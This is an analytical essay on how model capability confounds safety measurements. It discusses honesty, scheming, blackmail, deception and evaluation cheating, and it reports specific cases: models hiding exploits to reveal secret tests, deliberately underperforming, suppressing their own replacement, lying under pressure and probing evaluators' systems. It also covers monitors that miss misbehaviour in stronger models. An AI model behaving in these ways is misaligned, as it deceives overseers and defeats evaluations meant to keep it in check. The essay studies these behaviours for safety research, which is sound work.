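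Two checks suggest that the procedure mostly works. The automated results matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without pressure, whether it had been truthful, its answer matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (-0.60). A test that mixed accuracy and honesty could therefore show scores rising or falling with compute.

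The honesty score still partly depends on capability. It is 100% minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief to contradict. The last column below shows lies as a share of only the examples in which the model was clearly honest or clearly lied.

| Model | Accuracy | Clearly honest | Lied | Honesty score | Lies among clear cases |
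|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the weakest models tested, had the best honesty score. It was neither clearly honest nor clearly lying in 73% of the examples. In the clear cases, it lied more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

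The MASK paper addresses this by leaving out examples in which a model has no belief. This weakens the negative correlation with compute but doesn't eliminate it. The correlation disappears on a stricter version that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

The Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison within one family, where differences in safety training should be small. From the smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (72 billion), the lie rate rises from 15% to 49%. Among clear cases, it rises only from 49% to 68%. Much of the apparent increase in lying therefore occurs because the small models often have no belief or avoid the question. The remaining increase could reflect a greater willingness to lie, or greater skill at playing the part that the prompt assigns. The lie rate among clear cases doesn't rise steadily with size in Llama 3.1, where it is 56%,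 62% and 56% for the three sizes.

### Scheming takes skill

A weak model may look safe on tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, because it can't scheme. This is the opposite of the problem with tests of truthfulness. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the evaluator Apollo Research reran its December 2024 tests on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The more capable models schemed more on average, and in more sophisticated ways. But results varied widely between tasks. In several cases, a more capable model schemed significantly less on one task and significantly more on another.

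Apollo Research says its tests "mix capabilities and propensities". In one setting, the prompt gives the model a goal and adds that nothing else matters. Apollo Research had expected this to override the model's own inclinations and isolate its ability to scheme, but a model may see how to scheme and still choose not to. A scheming rate of 70% therefore doesn't show more skill than a rate of 30%, because propensity could account for the whole difference. Results also depend on both capability and propensity when the prompt gives a goal without adding that nothing else matters.

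Apollo Research considers only one version of one test a clean measure of propensity. In that version, the prompt gives the model no goal, and the model can deliberately do badly on questions to keep its knowledge from being removed. If it does, the tendency must come from its training. If the model never does this, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have worked out that a good score would have consequences.

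Comparing two versions of Claude Opus 4 comes closer to holding capability fixed. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research published results for both an early version and the released one. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one without the push, but the overall rates did not differ significantly with it. The released model could evidently still scheme, so the drop looks like a change in propensity. It still schemed more often than any of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's smaller line.

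Skill can also lower the measured rate of misbehavior. Newer models often checked file sizes and dates in the simulated environment and noticed when they were implausible, so Apollo Research had to make the scenarios more realistic. A model that recognizes a test may behave well for that reason. Apollo Research found that models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation and took it into account in less than 1% of cases, but it couldn't read the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

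### When lost capability looks like misalignment

Changes in capability can also distort comparisons of a model before and after further training. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. But such training can also make the model less capable, and a grader may count the additional wrong answers as deception or hallucination.

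Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to check for this. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. They also measured each model's capability before and after, using science questions, math problems and a test of following instructions. They flag a result as possibly confounded if the model loses more than five percentage points of capability and also behaves worse. They report the change in bad behavior as a shift, which is the rise in its rate divided by the largest possible rise, so going from 10% to 55% is a shift of 0.5.

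| Model | Average shift in bad behavior | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | -6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | -1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | -5.9 |

The two Gemma models shifted by almost the same amount, although one lost capability and the other gained a little, so a model can shift that much without losing capability. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers and found almost no shift, so further training alone doesn't explain the effect either.

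Ministral-3-14B is harder to judge because it had both the largest shift and the largest loss of capability. A loss of knowledge could explain part of its 0.73 shift in hallucination, but it is a poor explanation for the 0.64 shifts in dangerous and abusive content, where the grader looks for harm rather than errors. However, Ministral's share of coherent answers fell by 23 points, and EMERGE excludes incoherent answers from the behavior rates, so its results come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. Three capability tests could also miss a loss in some other skill that affects the behavior, and Domingues and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out.

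### Why a low correlation proves little

It is tempting to treat a low correlation with capability as proof that a test measures propensity. But a test that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. Noise can hide a strong relation too. If only 20% of the variance in a test's scores reflects lasting differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 will on average appear as

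0.8 × √0.20 = 0.36

which falls below the line that Ren and colleagues draw for "low" in *Safetywashing*. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and user ratings of general quality, and concludes that the two are largely decoupled. That may be right, but the number alone can't distinguish a good measure of propensity from a noisy one.

Opposite effects of capability can also cancel out. On HarmBench's harmful requests without jailbreaks, safety correlated with capability at -0.66 among base models and -0.18 among chat models. Stronger base models produced more harmful responses, presumably because they were better at doing what the prompt asked. Chat training offset most of that, probably because stronger models are also better at recognizing requests they should refuse. If so, capability still affects the safety of chat models, but the correlation is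 weak because its two effects mostly cancel.

The results of a valid test should also agree with those of other tests of the same property. Desai and colleagues examined 39 safety benchmarks and found that those with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be poor tests, or the label may cover several distinct properties. In either case, a researcher who plots one refusal benchmark against a capability index can't assume that another refusal benchmark would show the same trend.

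More direct evidence comes from deliberately changing the property and checking whether the score changes. When MASK added an instruction to be honest, the honesty score rose by 12 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 9 for Llama-2-13B. Adjusting the models' internal representations to favor honesty raised the scores by 7 and 13 points, respectively. The instruction gave the models no new knowledge, so the gains it produced are good evidence that the score responds to propensity.

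## When the same evaluations feed both axes

Even a safety test that measures propensity well can produce a misleading plot if the same results or behavior also affect the capability score, because the relation between the two axes is then partly circular. This happens most obviously when the capability index includes the safety test. It can also happen when a behavior such as refusing or cheating changes a model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks, or when both measures share a flaw in their setup, such as a biased grader.

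### A hallucination test inside the index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of, for example, admitting that it doesn't know.

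Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and declines the other 20%. Its hallucination rate is 30 / 50, or 60%, so AA-Omniscience contributes 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 7 points to the model's index value. Further training makes the model decline more often, so it answers only 5% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate falls to 10%, and the contribution rises to 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 90 = 9.5 points. The model's accuracy is still 50%, but a plot of hallucination against the index would show a more capable model that hallucinates less.

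Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* plots each model's net score on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, against version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which included AA-Omniscience. The plot can help a customer find a model that does well on both, but it is poor evidence that more intelligent models hallucinate less. The overlap can be larger in specialized indices, such as Artificial Analysis' Finance & Accounting Index, where AA-Omniscience's business questions have a weight of 25%.

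Plotting GPQA or the hacking tests Cybench and ExploitBench against the ECI has the same problem, because the ECI includes all three.

### How much correlation the overlap creates

If ten unrelated tests are each rescaled to a variance of 1 and then averaged, each test will correlate with the average because it is part of it. The sum of the ten has a variance of 10, and each test's covariance with the sum is 1, which comes entirely from the test itself. The correlation is therefore 1 / √10, or about 0.32.

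Capability benchmarks are correlated with each other, however, so a test that is unrelated to the rest can have little influence on the average. Suppose an index averages ten tests, each with a variance of 1, and nine of them move exactly together. The sum of those nine has a variance of 9², or 81. Adding the unrelated tenth test brings the variance to 82, and that test's correlation with the average is 1 / √82, or about 0.11.

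Real benchmarks fall between these cases. If each pair among the nine correlates at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, their sum has a variance of 9 + 72 × 0.73, or 61.6. An unrelated safety test would have a correlation of 1 / √62.6, or about 0.13, with an average that includes it. This correlation is too small to create a strong trend, but it can hide a weak one. A safety test that correlates at -0.10 with the average of the other nine would correlate at +0.03 with the average of all ten. A true correlation of -0.50 would shrink to -0.40.

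The effect also depends on how widely the models' scores vary, so an overlap that hardly matters across all models can matter much more among leading ones. Suppose non-hallucination rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and are unrelated to everything else in the Artificial Analysis index. At a weight of 5%, they contribute a standard deviation of 1.25 index points. If the rest of the index has a standard deviation of 10 points, the overlap alone produces a correlation of 0.12 between the index and the non-hallucination rate. Among leading models, the rest of the index might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, which raises the correlation to 0.53.

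### Leaving the test out

With a weighted average, anyone who has the component scores can remove the overlapping test and rescale the rest. For AA-Omniscience, the formula is

(index − 0.10 × accuracy − 0.05 × non-hallucination rate) / 0.85

If the model in the earlier example had an index value of 50 before its extra training and 52.5 after, the formula gives 50.6 both times, so the apparent gain in capability disappears.

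Removing both the accuracy and hallucination components from the index is safer than removing only the 5% for hallucination, because an error in the answer key can both lower a model's accuracy and make a correct answer look like a hallucination. Using half of the questions for the index and the other half for the safety measure is not enough either, since a model that guesses on one half will probably guess on the other.

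The drawback of removing AA-Omniscience is a narrower index. The general category then consists only of HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult questions, and the category's share of the index falls from 25% to 12%. Knowledge work, coding and science make up the other 88%.

To remove a test from the ECI, a researcher has to refit the whole index with Epoch AI's public code, and many models have few results. *LLM Benchmarks*, an outside comparison page that uses an earlier ECI version with 37 benchmarks, lists between 4 and 21 results per model, with a median of 8. Removing one test can take away an eighth of a typical model's data, and a model with only four results would then fall below Epoch AI's minimum.

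A researcher studying several safety tests from the same index can build a separate leave-one-out index for each, but then every plot has a slightly different horizontal axis. Removing all the tests at once keeps the axis the same but loses more data. This approach is usually worth trying first, with separate indices as the fallback if too many models drop out.

### Refusals and safeguards

The behavior a safety test measures can still affect the remaining benchmarks after the test is left out. A model that refuses a benchmark question normally gets no credit, even if it could have answered. Refusals are most likely in subjects such as hacking and biology, where developers train models to be careful.

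Anthropic's caution about cybersecurity may have lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result in METR's tests, as *How to game the METR plot* suggests. The post reports that the model had no successes on tasks that take people two to four hours, a range with only six samples, mostly from hacking contests. With so few samples, it is hard to tell caution from inability.

Safeguards outside the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a model would score 90% on a biology benchmark, but a filter sends 10% of the questions to a weaker model, which solves half of them. If the main model would have solved 90% of those questions too, the score falls to 86%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.2 in the ECI, this lowers the capability estimate from that benchmark by 1.9 points.

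Refusals and safeguards lower both a model's capability score and its harmful compliance. If some developers are stricter than others, models with higher capability scores will therefore seem more willing to help with harmful requests, even if capability and willingness are unrelated. The effect on a broad index is probably small. Artificial Analysis notes that scores can fall when every available provider blocks a question, but says the effect is not material. The effect would be larger on an index of cybersecurity or biology skills.

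One remedy is to run the capability benchmarks with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for its evaluation (METR, 2026). Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, because only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model. Even without external filters, a model keeps any refusals it learned in training. If the safety test uses the protected product while the capability test uses the unprotected model, the two axes describe different systems.

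### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately does badly on a capability test lowers its own index value. If a safety test also detects it scheming, the plot shows a fairly weak model that schemes often, although the model may be much stronger than its index value indicates. Among models that underperform to different degrees, those that underperform most would move furthest left on the plot, so scheming would seem to decline as capability rises.

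METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities.

If the check finds underperformance, the score is hard to correct because nobody knows what the model would have scored with full effort. The check requires access to the model's reasoning and works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. A researcher without that access can at least redraw the plot without the suspected models.

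### Cheating can raise or lower the score

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that tests of agents are especially vulnerable, because a model that can run code or use the internet has many ways to find unintended solutions.

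Evaluators have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model gets six runs per task. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in two runs, fails honestly in one and cheats successfully in three. Its success rate is 33% (2/6) if cheating counts as failure, 67% (2/3) if METR discards the cheating runs, and 83% (5/6) if they count as successes.

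METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months apart, corresponds to a 22-fold increase in task length under Ho and colleagues' equation. The scoring rule can therefore change an estimate as much as a year of progress does. It also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the standard method, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

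METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its task suite at the time was unreliable above 16 hours. It has since introduced harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks.

The scoring rule can create a trend in either direction on a safety plot. The following four imaginary models would each solve 60% of tasks if they never cheated. They cheat in randomly chosen runs, and the cheating always works.

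| Model | Cheating rate | Score if cheating is failure | Score if runs are discarded | Score if cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| L | 10% | 54% | 60% | 64% |
| M | 20% | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| N | 30% | 42% | 60% | 72% |

The correlation between cheating and capability is -1 if cheating counts as failure and +1 if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs gives the right answer here, but only because the models cheat at random. If they cheated only on tasks they would otherwise have failed, counting those runs as failures would correctly give every model 60%. Discarding them would give model N 60 / 70, or 86%. In METR's test of Sol, discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

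Since nobody knows how each run would have ended without cheating, it is best to score the runs both ways and plot both results. If the trend has the same sign in both plots, its direction doesn't depend on the scoring rule. If the sign changes, as in the table, the data are not enough to determine how cheating relates to capability. Scoring both ways takes considerable work because evaluators must first identify the runs that involved cheating. METR flags suspicious runs by hand, with language models and by keyword search, and several people then review them. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

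Researchers who use a published index can't easily rescore it, because the scoring rule is already built into the results. For example, FrontierCode, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, gives zero to any attempt that its scanner flags for looking up the solution.

Undetected cheating creates the opposite bias. It normally counts as success, so a model that hides its cheating well gets a higher capability score and a lower measured cheating rate. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

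*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If this decline is real, it would raise their capability scores wherever cheating counts as failure, even if the models had gained no new skills. In the table, a developer that moved from model N to model K would gain 18 percentage points. Part of any trend toward less cheating at higher capability could therefore come from the scoring rule.

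### Shared graders

Scores on two separate tests can also be correlated because the tests share a source of error. Artificial Analysis uses the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together make up 30% of its index. Suppose a researcher also uses Luna to grade a new honesty test. If Luna inflates every model's scores by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. But if it gives higher scores to the writing style of certain models, those models will seem both more capable and more honest.

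For example, let capability and honesty be unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 8 points, and let the grader's preferences add the same error to both scores, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between the measured scores is then

4² / (8² + 4²) = 0.20

Artificial Analysis reported slightly higher scores but largely the same ranking after the August 2026 grader upgrade, so most of the change was probably common to all models. Differences between neighboring models could still have shifted.

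Using a different grader for the safety test, preferably a model from another developer, removes the error that comes from sharing a grader. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws its graders from panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward any one family. The researcher has to check each additional grader against human judgments, and graders trained on similar data may still share some preferences.

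A grader can also become less suitable as the models it checks improve. METR had one model monitor whether another was secretly pursuing a second task, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) reports that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two. If a fixed monitor misses more misbehavior in stronger models, misbehavior will seem to fall as capability rises. A stronger monitor would help, but researchers would also have to run it on the older models' records to keep the results comparable.

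### Shared agent software and settings

An agent harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work on a task. Artificial Analysis uses one called mini-swe-agent for two tests that make up 25% of its index. In one of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, the harness stops any command after 30 seconds, so models have to run longer calculations in the background. A model that handles this badly will get a lower capability score. In a safety test with the same harness, it may also fail to finish a harmful task and so seem safer for a reason unrelated to its tendencies.

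Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR in which differences in setup mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks. The harness can affect conduct as well as skill, since METR believes that its own prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

Using a separate harness for the safety test prevents a weakness in one setup from affecting both scores. But it takes more engineering, and a model may do badly in only one of the harnesses, which makes the plot noisier. Running the safety test in two harnesses on a few models is an easier way to find out whether the choice of harness matters.

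Reasoning effort needs a different solution because, besides introducing error, it often makes a model more capable. The capability score and the safety score should therefore come from the same effort setting. If some models run at high effort and others at low effort, a trend across models may partly result from the difference in settings. The remedy is to test every model at the same two effort levels and compare the trends, which roughly doubles the amount of testing.

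Tests run on the same day can share temporary problems, such as a faulty connection to the model. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures. Testing on different days also helps, but the developer may update the model in between.

Readers often can't check this. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the evaluation date. The ECI is partly protected because it combines results from many sources, with different graders and harnesses. The Artificial Analysis index is more consistent across models, but one company's setup affects all of its results.

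### When overlap is harmless

Overlap does no harm when the index only describes the models in a study, as in Gringras and Salahshoor's comparison of academic papers with the frontier. Among the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap to the frontier was 3.52 points. Even if some of those papers used benchmarks that are part of the ECI, the conclusion that their models were behind the frontier would still hold. A safety report can likewise list ECI values next to its results to show how strong each model is.

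The overlap becomes a problem when a researcher claims that behavior changes with capability, or uses the index to adjust for capability. If low hallucination raises a model's index value, comparing two models with equal values removes part of the difference in hallucination that the comparison was meant to measure.

The full Artificial Analysis index is not useful for forecasting a new model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Calculating the index requires running AA-Omniscience on the model, which already measures that rate.

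## What comparisons across models have found

Researchers comparing models have found a correlation of 0.72 between good behavior and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), several correlations near zero, and one of -0.44 with a different capability score. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different behaviors and most covered too few models to estimate a correlation precisely.

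### An alignment score that rises with the ECI

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence that more capable models behave better. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios that put pressure on the model to behave badly. In one, the model has criticized a flawed business plan, and the user cites experience in a startup accelerator to get it to withdraw the criticism. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy protection, strategic deception and acceptance of shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades correlated at 0.84 with the average grades of human raters.

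Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others. Petrova and Burden applied principal component analysis to the 37 scores, as other researchers have done with capability benchmarks. The first component, which they call a general alignment factor, accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the second for only 7.8%. Among the 19 models with an ECI score, this factor correlated with the ECI at 0.72. The 95% interval for a sample of that size is about 0.39 to 0.88, so the true correlation is probably at least moderate.

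The relation is so visible partly because the score covers 37 behaviors. Noise in a single short test can hide a real relation, but much of it cancels out across many behaviors. The scenarios mostly test what a model does under pressure, so the correlation is harder to dismiss than one between the ECI and scores on an ethics quiz.

The reason the more capable models did better is less clear. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open-weight models 3.41, but the developers of closed models tend to have both the strongest models and the most resources for safety training. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores, compared with about 35% for nine random groups. All three Anthropic models scored at least 4.33, while all three Mistral models scored at most 3.16. Mistral Large 3 came last, behind Mistral Small 3.2. Petrova and Burden acknowledge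 that the general factor could come from developers training many behaviors at once.

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative weight in the general factor. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with the other behaviors, because an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but give them up on command to be controllable. But the weight is only -0.113, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 24 models. Other behaviors had little room to vary, with average scores of 4.65 for refusing harmful content and 4.83 for not underperforming on purpose.

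### A negative correlation that shrank

Wang and colleagues found the opposite relation for a narrower behavior, with more capable models tending to behave worse. They put models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information, with 100 decisions per model. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The study's capability score averages standardized results on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and GPQA. Among 21 models, this score had a correlation of -0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Among 20 models, it had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks.

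Across the 20 models with both results, capability correlated positively with doing the job (+0.60) and negatively with avoiding harm (-0.41). The 95% interval for the gap between the two correlations runs from 0.49 to 1.48. The difference may not hold for other models.

Wang and colleagues then added 19 models in two stages. They rescaled the capability score for the larger set, which changed the original correlation from -0.44 to -0.45.

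| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 21 | -0.45 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
| All models | 40 | -0.16 |

Before the second addition of models, the researchers predicted that the correlation across all the models would fall between -0.20 and +0.25, and it did. They also predicted that the uncertainty interval would exclude -0.44, but it didn't. For 40 models, the interval runs from roughly -0.45 to +0.16, so the relation could be anything from moderately negative to weakly positive. The change could be due to chance. A different mix of developers doesn't explain it, because subsets that matched the original mix had a median correlation of -0.17.

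Within single developers, the correlations varied in sign and averaged -0.14. Models with similar capability scores but different developers often behaved differently.

### Seven models were too few

Small samples can easily mislead: a correlation that Wang and colleagues found between two safety tests on seven models nearly disappeared with 18 models. The tests were R-Judge, scored here by the share of harmless cases that a model correctly clears, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was -0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and refusing to do harm, and +0.02 with 18.

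They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as many as we would expect from two unrelated tests. The result for all 18 models is also fragile, since leaving out one developer's models can move it as low as -0.22 or as high as +0.39. The correlation between MMLU and the same R-Judge score, described earlier as weak, had been 0.85 for the first nine models.

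Many studies of the newest models have samples of this size. A researcher with seven frontier models could publish a strong trend in either direction that disappears when the next ten models come out.

### The scoring rule can change the sign

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe cases that a model flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

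F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the cases are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell safe and unsafe cases apart to some degree. o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless cases safe but scored only 0.70.

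The relationship between R-Judge and other behavior also depends on how R-Judge is scored. Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge scores with avoidance of blackmail and leaks in the same 18 models, adjusting for capability. The correlation was +0.41 when they scored R-Judge by harmless cases cleared, +0.19 when they weighted harmless and unsafe cases equally, and -0.46 when they used recall. A researcher who reported only one of these correlations could therefore claim that better judgment goes with either better or worse behavior, depending on the score used.

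AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but it was also one of the weakest on GPQA, so its score may partly reflect harmful tasks that it attempted but failed to complete.

Ceiling effects can also affect these comparisons. When Wang and colleagues tried to jailbreak 22 models with a single well-known role-play prompt, 11 refused every request, so the test couldn't rank them. Averaging results from three jailbreak prompts left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, adjusted for capability, rose from +0.50 to +0.72. The higher figure is based on 19 models and has a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Capability had a correlation of only +0.08 with jailbreak resistance in the original set of models, and +0.34 among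 41 models. Another test of harmful compliance was therefore more useful than a capability score for predicting whether a model would comply with harmful requests.

### Resistance to attack and cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found only a weak relation between capability and resistance to attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' GPQA scores with the success rate of attacks from a public contest. GPQA scores explained 9.7% of the variance in attack success, a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.31. This is close to the +0.34 that Wang and colleagues found for their larger set.

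AISI attributes most of the difference in models' resistance to jailbreaks to the effort developers put into defenses. In one comparison, its experts needed ten minutes to find a reliable jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than seven hours in another released within six months of it. Defenses also often cover some subjects much better than others, so a model's resistance to biological misuse may be a poor guide to its resistance in other areas.

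*PropensityBench*, which reported the 0.10 correlation between safety and user ratings mentioned earlier, also found a similar contrast between strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest rates of unsafe behavior despite a top rating, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a much lower rate than most models rated above it. Using ratings instead of the ECI probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since Gringras and Salahshoor found that the two agree closely.

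In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the rate of cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability either. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system without breaking the rules of the exercise. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI concludes that the details of each model's training matter a great deal to how often it cheats.

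AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because the language model that checked for cheating may have missed some cases. If it missed more in stronger models, the true rate could be rising.

Cheating can become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a setup error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were well protected, but a more capable model might find a way in.

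Comparisons of larger and smaller models from one developer also don't settle whether more capable models behave more safely. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the larger of two gpt-oss models manipulated a pass rate that the smaller one reported honestly, but the larger of two Qwen3.6 models was safer.

### Deception depends on the task

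Even a single behavior can relate to capability in different ways. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured deception by nine models in 1,532 tasks that involved using tools, writing code or managing long projects. For example, an agent might claim to have downloaded a file after the tool reported that the file doesn't exist. Because the agent has the relevant facts, a false claim is less likely to be an honest mistake.

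Each task comes in a neutral version and a version with an added reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat of replacement or weak checking. Claude Fable 5 judged the results and agreed with human reviewers in 97 of 100 cases. The table shows how often six of the models deceived when they had a reason to.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 99% |
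| Grok 4.5 | 55% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27% | 11% | 94% |

Xu and colleagues compared deception on each kind of task with the closest Artificial Analysis benchmark, rather than with a composite index. The more capable models generally deceived less in tool use but slightly more in coding. On long projects, five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of tasks, which left little variation for capability to explain.

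A composite index could not have predicted both of the first two patterns well. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between deception in tool use and deception in coding is -0.13, so no single score can have a correlation above 0.66 with both. Averaging the three rates into one deception score would lose most of what the study found.

Models with similar capability also deceived at very different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on the benchmark for long projects, but GLM deceived in 94% of those tasks and Sol in 48%. On coding, the Claude models deceived more than GPT models of about the same ability.

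The result for one model can depend even more on the version of the task. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of long projects in the neutral version and in nearly 100% when it had a reason to. A plot of the neutral results would show it as one of the most honest models. But more pressure doesn't always produce more deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four reasons to deceive at once instead of one, its deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, and it refused far more often. They think the combination made the manipulation easier to recognize.

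### What prompts models to misbehave

Changing a model's situation can reveal more about its motives than measuring how often it misbehaves overall. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces at AISI to study such changes. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant itself. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

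Six of the features are strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent with goals of its own. They include a threat of replacement, a conflict between the AI's goals and people's goals, and whether anyone will review the AI's actions. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how independently to act. The researchers estimated how much each feature changes the odds of misbehavior. Using odds lets them compare models that misbehave rarely with models that misbehave often, since doubling the odds takes a rate from about 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

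To find out how much of the behavior the strategic features explain, Järviniemi and colleagues compared how well four statistical models fit the data. One used only the strategic features, one only the non-strategic features, one all 12 and one none of them. If S, N and B are the improvements in fit that the strategic features, the non-strategic features and all 12 together bring over the model with no features, then

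strategic share = (S − N + B) / (2 × B)

For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 give (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55%. The formula divides any overlap equally between the two sets of features. In the real data, the result was slightly more than half overall and between 30% and 70% for most models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked whether the strategic share changes with capability. They sorted the models into four groups by METR's time horizon, using release dates and related models to place those that METR had not tested. The share showed no clear trend across the groups. As a check, they plotted the share for individual models against the ECI and again saw no strong trend.

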